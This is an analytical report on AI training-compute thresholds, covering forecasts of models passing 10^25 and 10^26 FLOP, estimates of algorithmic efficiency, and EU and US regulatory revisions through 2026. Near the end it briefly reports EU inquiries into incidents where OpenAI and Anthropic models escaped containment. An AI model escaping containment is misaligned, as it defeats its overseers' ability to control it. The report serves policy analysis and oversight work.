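Fewer models have passed 10^26. The later copy of Epoch AI's data in *Power & grid demand* ranks three above it, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and puts GPT-5, the next largest, below it. The mid-2025 list also put Claude Opus 4 above it, at 1.5 × 10^26, but that estimate was speculative and its range started at 5 × 10^25.

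### Why forecasters expect the count to accelerate

A fixed threshold covers few models at first because few developers use close to the record amount of compute. Historically, about three notable models a year have used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, according to Epoch AI, while many more have used far less. As the record rises, the threshold falls into the range where most developers work. Epoch AI's median forecast is that 10^26 FLOP, a frontier amount in 2025, will be average for a notable model in 2030. The number of notable models released each year is also rising, so more models cross the threshold each year than the year before.

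Epoch AI turned this reasoning into a forecast in four steps:

1. It projected the largest training run from spending on hardware, the performance each dollar buys and the length of the run.
2. It assumed that other models would fall below the largest run in roughly the pattern seen from 2010 to 2024, adjusted for how many developers stay near the frontier.
3. It projected the number of notable models per year, which had grown by 18% a year.
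4. It drew simulated models from these projections and counted those above each threshold.

In the median scenario, the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year until 2030. The other scenarios differ in spending, the number of models and how many of those models are close to the record.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
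|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI first assumed $300 billion and $2 trillion for the two higher scenarios, but reduced these figures because the data centres would have needed an implausible amount of electricity.

The forecast already looks high, judging by the models whose compute outsiders can estimate. Its median was ten models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, but a copy of Epoch AI's own data from about June 2026 lists only three. The count is on course to fall short of even the conservative figure for 2027. Secrecy may explain some of the shortfall, and the move to smaller models such as GPT-5 may explain the rest.

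Kumar and colleagues (2025) used the same Epoch AI dataset, so their forecast is not independent. They built scenarios for how much training compute each year's new models would use, then counted the models above each threshold. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. They too expect each year to add more models than the last. Epoch AI's median forecast of 80 models above 10^26 by 2028 and 235 by 2030 implies around 140 at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and colleagues' range.

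Both forecasts could also be too low for a regulator's purposes, because a model well below the frontier often fails Epoch AI's tests for being notable. In May 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. The same will happen at 10^25 and 10^26 as the frontier moves further beyond those levels. Epoch AI also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. A law that treated them separately would cover more models.

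### Growth during the EU's legislative delay

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, but the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began only in August 2026. Over those 32 months, the record would grow by a factor of about 40 (4^2.65) if it quadrupled each year, and about 70 if it grew fivefold each year.

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | Projected record at 4 times a year | Largest known run |
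|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Political agreement | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP (Gemini Ultra) |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP (Gemini Ultra) |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
| August 2026 | Enforcement powers begin | 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |

The projection was almost exactly right when the duties began, but a year later it was four times too high, at least for known models. The known record grew tenfold over the whole period, or about 2.4 times a year. If a model trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP came out in 2026, as the forum discussions suggest, the record grew 26-fold, or about 3.4 times a year.

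Even the slower growth left the threshold further below the largest run. 10^25 FLOP was a fifth of the largest run in December 2023 and a fiftieth by the time enforcement began. If the threshold had been set at ten times the record, a model would still have passed it after 20 months of growth at four times a year, a year before anyone could enforce the rules. Negotiators who trusted that trend would have had to choose about 2 × 10^27 FLOP to match the record in August 2026. That turned out to be four times the largest known run, so the threshold would have covered no known model.

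## Does a fixed amount of compute keep standing for the same capability?

A developer with 10^25 FLOP can train a more capable model each year, because methods and training text keep improving. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, roughly matched GPT-4's test scores with about a sixth of the training compute. Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Since late 2024, developers have also relied more on techniques that improve a model with little or no additional training compute.

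### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers express algorithmic progress through effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference year

If methods have become three times as efficient since 2023, a model trained now with 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, a developer can use this gain to match a 2023 model with a third of the compute or to surpass it with the same compute.

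Researchers estimate the gain in two main ways. They can pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how quickly the compute needed fell. Or they can fit one equation to many models, relating performance to compute and release date.

The best-known estimate, from 2024, uses an equation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They took DeepMind's loss formula and replaced the parameters N and tokens D with effective quantities that grow with the publication year Y:

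N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the rates of progress, fitted to best explain why newer models have a lower loss than older ones with the same number of parameters and amount of training text. Because compute is about 6ND, the two gains multiply. If better methods doubled the effective parameters every 12 months and the effective text every 20 months, effective compute would double every 7.5 months.

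The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation. In their preferred version, the required compute halved every 6.1 months, and pooling several versions gave 7.5 months. They summarised this as a halving about every eight months, or a roughly threefold reduction each year. Their interval of 2 to 22 months corresponds to a yearly reduction of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

The central estimate, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute. Ho and colleagues warned against taking this literally, because their data showed no saving as large as 10,000-fold. They also found that growth in compute had improved performance more than better algorithms had.

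### Why later estimates range from 1.6 to 60 times a year

Part of the spread comes from small samples. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed models on a common scale of capability and found, by its main method, that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year. As a check, the paper also looked directly for models that had matched earlier ones with less compute. This gave factors from 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, and the paper calls the check "quite unreliable". For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a month's progress would give a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year.

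The highest estimate also comes from direct comparisons. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* drew a trend line for each of several capability levels and averaged the slopes, giving more weight to the lines its author trusted more. The median slope was much lower, at 16 times a year. Epoch AI reports that the author's overall guess was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

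The studies also count different things as progress. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach held the data and model size fixed and found a gain of only about 1.6 times a year. Comparisons of released models also include improvements in the training text, such as better filtering and text written by other models. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the measured progress, though the evidence is incomplete.

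The efficiency gain can also depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 FLOP of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to the compute used in 2023, the study estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers accounted for 72% of that on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from adopting DeepMind's balance of parameters and text.

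At 10^23 FLOP, this works out to about 2.2 times a year. But none of the experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP, so the result depends on a trend holding over another five orders of magnitude. Both large changes were also public before GPT-4 came out, so the study is a poor guide to progress since then.

If gains do grow with scale, the largest developers benefit most from a new method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical case in which one method doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it a thousandfold at 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. Such a method would greatly increase what a model at the threshold could do but barely help someone training a small one.

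The equations in the 2024 study rest on the assumption that all developers were equally efficient at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the answer in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

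Several estimates are nevertheless close to the original figure of a threefold improvement a year. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. The first comes from the 2024 study, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025) and is based on the price of running models on benchmarks, which fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year before the researchers adjusted for cheaper chips and competition. These estimates are of different quantities, so their agreement only weakly supports any one of them.

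The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, citing a 2024 study, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Anson Ho, that study's first author, now guesses that the factor is about 10 once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

The capability that a compute threshold represents over time depends heavily on how fast training methods are assumed to improve. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so once methods are 2.1 times as efficient, matching its performance would take only 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. If efficiency triples every year, this takes ln(2.1)/ln(3) = 0.68 years, or about eight months.

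| Saving per year | Source of the rate | Months until GPT-4's performance needs less than 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed for it by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 19 | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 8 | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 5 | 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10 times | Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | 4 | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 60 times | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 2 | 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

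### DeepSeek-V3 as a test

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because DeepSeek published the figures needed to calculate its compute. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The reported chip time supports this. Willison's *deepseek v3* gives 2,788,000 hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Dividing the total number of operations by that time gives 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, a third of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as many chip-hours on a similar amount of text.

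The table compares the two models before post-training. The GPT-4 scores are from OpenAI, and those for DeepSeek-V3 are the commonly cited results from its developer.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 86.4 | 87.1 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | 80.9 | 89.0 |
| ARC (challenge set) | School science | 96.3 | 95.3 |
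| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 67.0 | 65.2 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 87.5 | 84.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 92.0 | 89.3 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | 95.3 | 88.9 |

DeepSeek-V3 is ahead of GPT-4 on two tests, slightly behind on four and clearly behind on HellaSwag. Each company ran its own tests, and OpenAI had included some of GSM8K's practice problems in GPT-4's training text, which probably helped its score there. On this evidence, the two models are about equal.

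DeepSeek-V3 reached that level 21 months after GPT-4 with 6.4 times less compute, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.9 a year. Across Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4's compute, that factor ranges from 1.7 to 4.4. The central figure is close to the 2024 estimate, but it comes from comparing just two models, built by different companies. If anyone else had matched GPT-4 with even less compute by then, the real decline was faster.

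Epoch AI gets a similar answer by comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scored far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI estimates from this difference that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

Stanford's AI Index reported a larger change, a 142-fold drop in the size of the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, from 540 billion parameters in 2022 (PaLM) to 3.8 billion in 2024 (Microsoft's Phi-3-mini). PaLM looks like the wrong starting point, because Chinchilla had scored 67.6% with 70 billion parameters about a week before PaLM appeared. Measured from Chinchilla, the drop was about 18-fold.

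Training compute fell by less than model size because Phi-3-mini trained on far more text per parameter. Its training took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, based on the commonly cited figure of 3.3 trillion tokens. PaLM used about 34 times as much compute, and Chinchilla about 7.5 times as much. The comparison with Chinchilla implies that the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of about 2.6 per year.

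DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the compute set by the EU threshold. A regulator who chose 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 to cover models like GPT-4 could therefore no longer rely on that threshold to cover them a year later.

### Small models that learn from large ones

Phi-3-mini also learned partly from text that other models had written. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The student learns from examples chosen or written by a system that already performs the task well, so it needs much less compute to reach a similar level. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI.

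The usual count of training compute includes only the student. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to write 3 trillion tokens and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The total depends on where the count begins:

| What the count includes | Running total |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Generating the text as well | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Training the teacher as well | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

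The EU's rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data. In this case, that makes the student model's total 18 times larger but still below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The student would exceed the threshold only if the teacher's own training compute were added too. Adding it for every small model would be hard to justify, because many students can share a teacher and each would be assigned all of the teacher's training compute.

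Epoch AI notes that distillation lets developers reproduce existing capabilities with less compute but doesn't let them surpass the best models on the same compute. This limit matters for oversight because distillation helps followers catch up only after someone has trained the teacher model.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. Pre-training compute was therefore a good estimate of the total, which is partly why Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training.

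The balance between pre-training and post-training changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it required far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months. Tripling post-training from there would double a model's total compute, so Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to end within about a year.

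The amount of compute used for post-training can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. A model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 1% more for post-training stays well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If its developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU would include that model because it counts both stages, but a count of pre-training alone would leave it out.

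Outsiders also know less about post-training. Developers disclose so little about the compute they use for it that Epoch AI could find no reliable measurement of how fast its efficiency is improving. Anthropic has published an informal estimate of threefold a year, but didn't give its reasoning.

### Extra computation at the time of use

A developer or customer can improve a finished model's answers without changing its training compute by letting it compute for longer. The model can write more steps of reasoning, look up documents, or produce several answers and keep the best.

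The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate when a program can check the answers, as with code that has to pass a test. If a model solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success, and 44 give it a 99% chance. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the gain is usually smaller.

The extra computation is tiny compared with training. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and uses about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so a 10,000-token chain of reasoning takes 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP. Its training took over four billion times as much. A user can therefore multiply the computation spent on one hard problem by a thousand at modest cost.

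*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says one of the main reasons compute thresholds lose their meaning is that the same trained model can present different risks depending on how people run it. A regulator could test a model by running it with a lot of computation, but if a training-compute threshold decides which models get tested, a model below it would not be.

### Sara Hooker's critique

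The computer scientist Sara Hooker made many of these points in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), before reasoning models appeared. She argued that fixed thresholds were likely to fail because the link between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better data, better training methods and extra computation during use could all make a model more capable without much more training compute.

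Her main evidence was a public ranking of open models, in which more and more large models scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Falcon-180B, for example, did worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B. But this evidence compares parameter counts, which overstate the change in compute. Llama 3 8B has 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon-180B, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so it took only about five times less compute.

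Hooker also objected that neither government had justified its number. A threshold set too low would cover too many models, and one set too high would be "decorative". Setting it well requires knowing which abilities appear at which scale, and she judged that researchers had predicted this poorly. Some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised personal data, were already increasing with scale in models far below either threshold.

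She also objected that the laws did not define the measurement precisely enough. When a measure becomes a target, people have a reason to manipulate it, and unclear rules about what to count make that easier.

### The reply, and what happened in 2025 and 2026

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, but reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which is only to select models for closer examination. They also distinguish general progress, which gradually lowers the compute everyone needs, from evading a threshold, which still reduces the performance of a developer's model.

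Another argument for keeping the thresholds is that a method that lets a small developer match last year's best model usually also lets a large developer build a better one, as the definition of effective compute implies. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to examine, because their capabilities are the hardest to predict. On this view, training compute still indicates where new capabilities are likely to appear, even as older ones take less compute to reach.

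Later models have supported Hooker's view that the relationship between compute and capability is unstable. Less than six months after her essay, DeepSeek-V3 reached GPT-4's level with less compute than the EU threshold. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with about a sixth of the compute. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in 2025, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies, according to Epoch AI. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varied 41-fold within a single company, which shows that such cases are common.

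Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, but reasoning models changed it faster. Their advice to leave out post-training also depended on a ratio that soon changed. Their estimate that post-training is worth 5 to 20 times more training compute has proved more accurate, since the tenfold saving Epoch AI attributes to reasoning methods is within that range.

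A weaker version of the claim that compute helps identify the leading models still holds. GPT-5's compute was about six times the EU threshold, and Mertens and colleagues found that compute mattered most for the highest-scoring models. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the claim holds for the leading models of 2026, because no developer has published the necessary figures.

### Finding the most advanced models

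Much of the disagreement comes from treating two aims as one. A regulator may want to find the most advanced models of the day, whatever they can do, or every model above a fixed level of danger, however old or small. Compute works much better for the first aim.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, defended thresholds for the first purpose. It granted that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but said the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first.

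GPT-5 shows that the most advanced model no longer has to be the one trained with the most compute. A threshold set well below the largest run's compute can still cover such a model, as the EU's did when GPT-5 came out.

Even with a wide margin, a compute threshold can miss a capable model. Willison judged DeepSeek-V3 comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024, though its compute was below both thresholds. Compute is therefore good enough for making a first list of the most advanced models, but someone also has to look for strong models missing from it.

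A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise over time, or it will also cover ordinary models as the frontier advances. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and few of those will be among the most advanced of their time.

### Finding every model above a fixed level of danger

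The second aim requires a threshold to fall as methods improve. Suppose that 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 marked a level of capability that regulators considered dangerous. By August 2026, when the EU's enforcement powers began, the equivalent would be:

| Saving per year | Equivalent of 10^25 FLOP after 32 months |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 times | 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10 times | 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP |

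The answers differ by a factor of more than 100, so a regulator could not simply use a formula to adjust the threshold. The lowest figure is also doubtful, because Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones by using every modern method.

Even the middle estimate would be difficult to use as a threshold. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $370,000, which many small companies and universities could afford. The threshold would also cover many models far from the frontier. It would not cover distilled models that reached the same capability with less compute, or account for what users could gain from extra computation.

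The danger posed by a fixed capability can change, however. Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency gains set only the fastest rate at which a threshold might have to fall. If defenders learn to use AI to repair software flaws before attackers find them, a given hacking ability becomes less dangerous, and the threshold could fall more slowly or even rise. If attackers become more numerous or more willing to use AI, there is less room to slow the fall or raise the threshold.

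Better methods also let more developers reach any given capability. Lowering the threshold to keep covering that capability would put duties on more small companies and give regulators more models to oversee. Raising it to avoid those burdens would exempt models that regulators once considered dangerous.

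## How have lawmakers revised the thresholds or added other tests?

Lawmakers have mostly kept the same numbers and added other conditions, such as a minimum revenue for the developer. In late November 2026 the EU's threshold was still 10^25 FLOP, the number its negotiators had chosen three years earlier. President Trump had revoked the US order that contained the 10^26 threshold, but state legislators had reused the number.

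### Raise the threshold or lower it?

DeepSeek's models became widely known in January 2025. Some months later, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the legal news service Out-Law that developers had probably trained many models with more than 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less. The growing number of covered models is a reason to raise the threshold, but DeepSeek's efficiency favors lowering it. Regnier said that the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should add tests of capability, but he did not say whether the threshold should rise or fall.

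Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* describes political pressures to move the threshold in either direction. A higher threshold would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape. A report for the Commission by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had cited the extra duties on general-purpose models as an example of rules that hold back innovation. A lower threshold would reflect the likelihood that other developers would copy DeepSeek's methods.

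Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would have excluded GPT-5. Lowering it to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek-V3, but also the much weaker Falcon-180B, and would still have narrowly missed Kimi K2.

Cheaper hardware gives lawmakers another reason to raise the threshold, but only if they want to spare small companies. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the cost of 10^25 FLOP fell from about $7 million in 2024 to about $3.5 million in 2026. Lower training costs don't make a model less dangerous, so this argument is about which companies can bear the regulatory duties.

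### A fixed, an updated or a relative number

A fixed threshold is the easiest for a developer to plan around because it does not depend on what anyone else does, but what it signifies changes over time. A regulator who can update the threshold can correct for this, but has to decide when and by how much. Companies planning a training run then cannot be sure which threshold will apply when the run ends.

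Lawmakers could instead define the threshold as a share of the largest training run so far. When the EU's negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP, that was a fifth of Gemini Ultra's estimated compute. The table shows how a threshold set at a fifth or a tenth of the largest run would have changed over time.

| Date | Largest known run | One fifth | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
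| February 2025 | Grok 3, 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |

With the threshold at a fifth, OpenAI could have released GPT-5 in August 2025 without meeting any of the duties for the most advanced models. A threshold of a tenth would have barely covered GPT-5. A relative threshold works well when the best models are also the largest, which was not the case in 2025.

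It also makes each developer's duties depend on compute figures that other companies keep secret. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's compute is uncertain, and if the true figure were half as large, the threshold would be half as high. One company could also free all its competitors from regulation by training one enormous model.

The US Commerce Department came close to a relative rule in January 2025, when it announced export controls on the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since foreign buyers could already download something better. The controls would therefore have loosened as open models improved. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule, so it never became clear how officials would have compared the models.

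### The EU's unused power to change 10^25

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it still reflects the state of the art. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either institution can block the measure by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

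The procedure is fast enough to keep up with growth in training compute. At fourfold annual growth, the largest training run grows by about 40% in three months and doubles in six. The Commission's power to decide what "necessary" means is a harder problem than speed.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months, and described the issue as an early test of how the law would balance adaptability against legal predictability.

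In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act but left its compute threshold unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but not the classification rules between them. It also rewrites the article on delegated acts, but keeps the Commission's power to change the threshold. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and their best-known effect was to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, which don't depend on training compute.

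There is no sign of a delegated act changing the number either. A new panel of 60 independent experts might propose one, since The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* lists model classification among the panel's subjects. However, the European Commission's account of the panel's November 2026 discussions, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control as initial areas of work, but not the threshold.

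The Commission does regularly update technical limits for chips in the EU's list of goods that need an export licence, which it revises each year, also by delegated act. The list already covered chips above 6,000 on a scale of peak computing power. In November 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update*, the Commission added data-centre chips between 1,600 and 6,000 if they also have enough performance per square millimetre. The second condition catches chips that stay under the main limit but are still useful in large numbers.

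The comparison with 10^25 is not entirely fair. Most changes to the export list implement agreements between governments, and the additional chip controls also followed commitments by the member states. For the AI Act's threshold, the Commission would have to choose a number itself and defend it. Still, the chip rules show that the EU can update numerical limits frequently, both legally and in practice.

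### The guidelines of July 2025

In 2025, the European Commission set a new compute threshold for the AI Act's lower tier, which covers general-purpose models. The Act defines these models by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks, which gives developers little to measure. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide an indicative test, which a model meets if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding on companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

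The Commission had first proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission explained the increase in a footnote. Several of its example models took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, but universities and non-profits had built them purely for research, and the Commission decided they were not typical of the models the law should cover.

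The new number came from the Act's passage about models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission converted this into compute, saying that 10^23 FLOP was typical for such a model trained on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters would need this much text to reach it:

D = 10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13, or 17 trillion tokens

A model with one billion parameters would need a great deal of training text to reach the final threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Meta's LLaMA-7B had seven times as many parameters but took only 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so it would have been above the draft threshold of 10^22 and below the final one. Raising the threshold therefore excluded many models that seem to meet the Act's own description.

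Neither part of the test is conclusive. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count, because it produces no text, speech or pictures. A model that produces text but can only transcribe speech does not count either. In exceptional cases, a model below 10^23 FLOP can count if it is general enough. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability and says it may use benchmarks in future.

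### Modified models and the one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes legally responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

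Few customers will modify a model using anywhere near enough compute for the rule to apply. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modification would need almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than enough to train a new model above the EU's main threshold. The rule largely resolves Heim's worry about separate reports for every fine-tuned version.

The one-third test's weakness is that it measures the compute used to modify a model rather than the effect of the modification. Removing a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars would make it considerably more dangerous but fall far below the threshold. The original developer still has duties concerning such misuse, but the person who removed the safeguards does not become the model's provider.

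Developers who keep working on their own models face a stricter rule. The Commission treats everything a developer does after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model, so the total computation keeps growing and can pass 10^25 long after release. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would therefore count as one model. The total excludes computation used only to test a model.

Developers have to estimate the total before the large run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, their notification to the Commission must give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how they calculated it. If the estimate is below 10^25, they must keep tracking the total for as long as they develop the model.

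### A fixed threshold with a moving exception

The EU test is partly relative, because a developer can contest its model's classification by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones at the time. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have had little chance of escaping classification in December 2023, when it would have been one of the largest in the world, but it would have a reasonable case in late 2026.

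The developer must supply the evidence, which can include actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept the argument that safety measures have removed the risk, because the duties exist to make developers assess and reduce that risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case, so a developer cannot delay them by filing a weak objection.

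This weakens the case for raising the threshold, but the Commission may still have to judge many models one by one if more than a hundred exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, as forecasters expect. A higher threshold would settle the easy cases automatically.

A capable model below 10^25 is covered only if the Commission designates it. Out-Law thought an app as popular as DeepSeek was a likely candidate. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The power to designate makes a lower threshold less necessary, provided that officials notice the capable models below the current one.

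### What the EU has done with its powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can test models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer that passes the threshold and fails to notify it.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Developers of general-purpose models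 must publish these summaries whether or not the models pose systemic risk, so the lower threshold of 10^23 is probably the one that matters for many of these companies.

In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. It asked whether the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. None of the publicly known requests depends on whether a model used more than 10^25 FLOP. The threshold helps determine which developers have safety duties, and the investigations concern what those developers did.

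The Commission still depends on the companies' own calculations of compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including those about compute. This capacity is most needed for models close to the threshold, because an outside estimate cannot settle whether they are above or below it.

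### The end of the federal threshold in the United States

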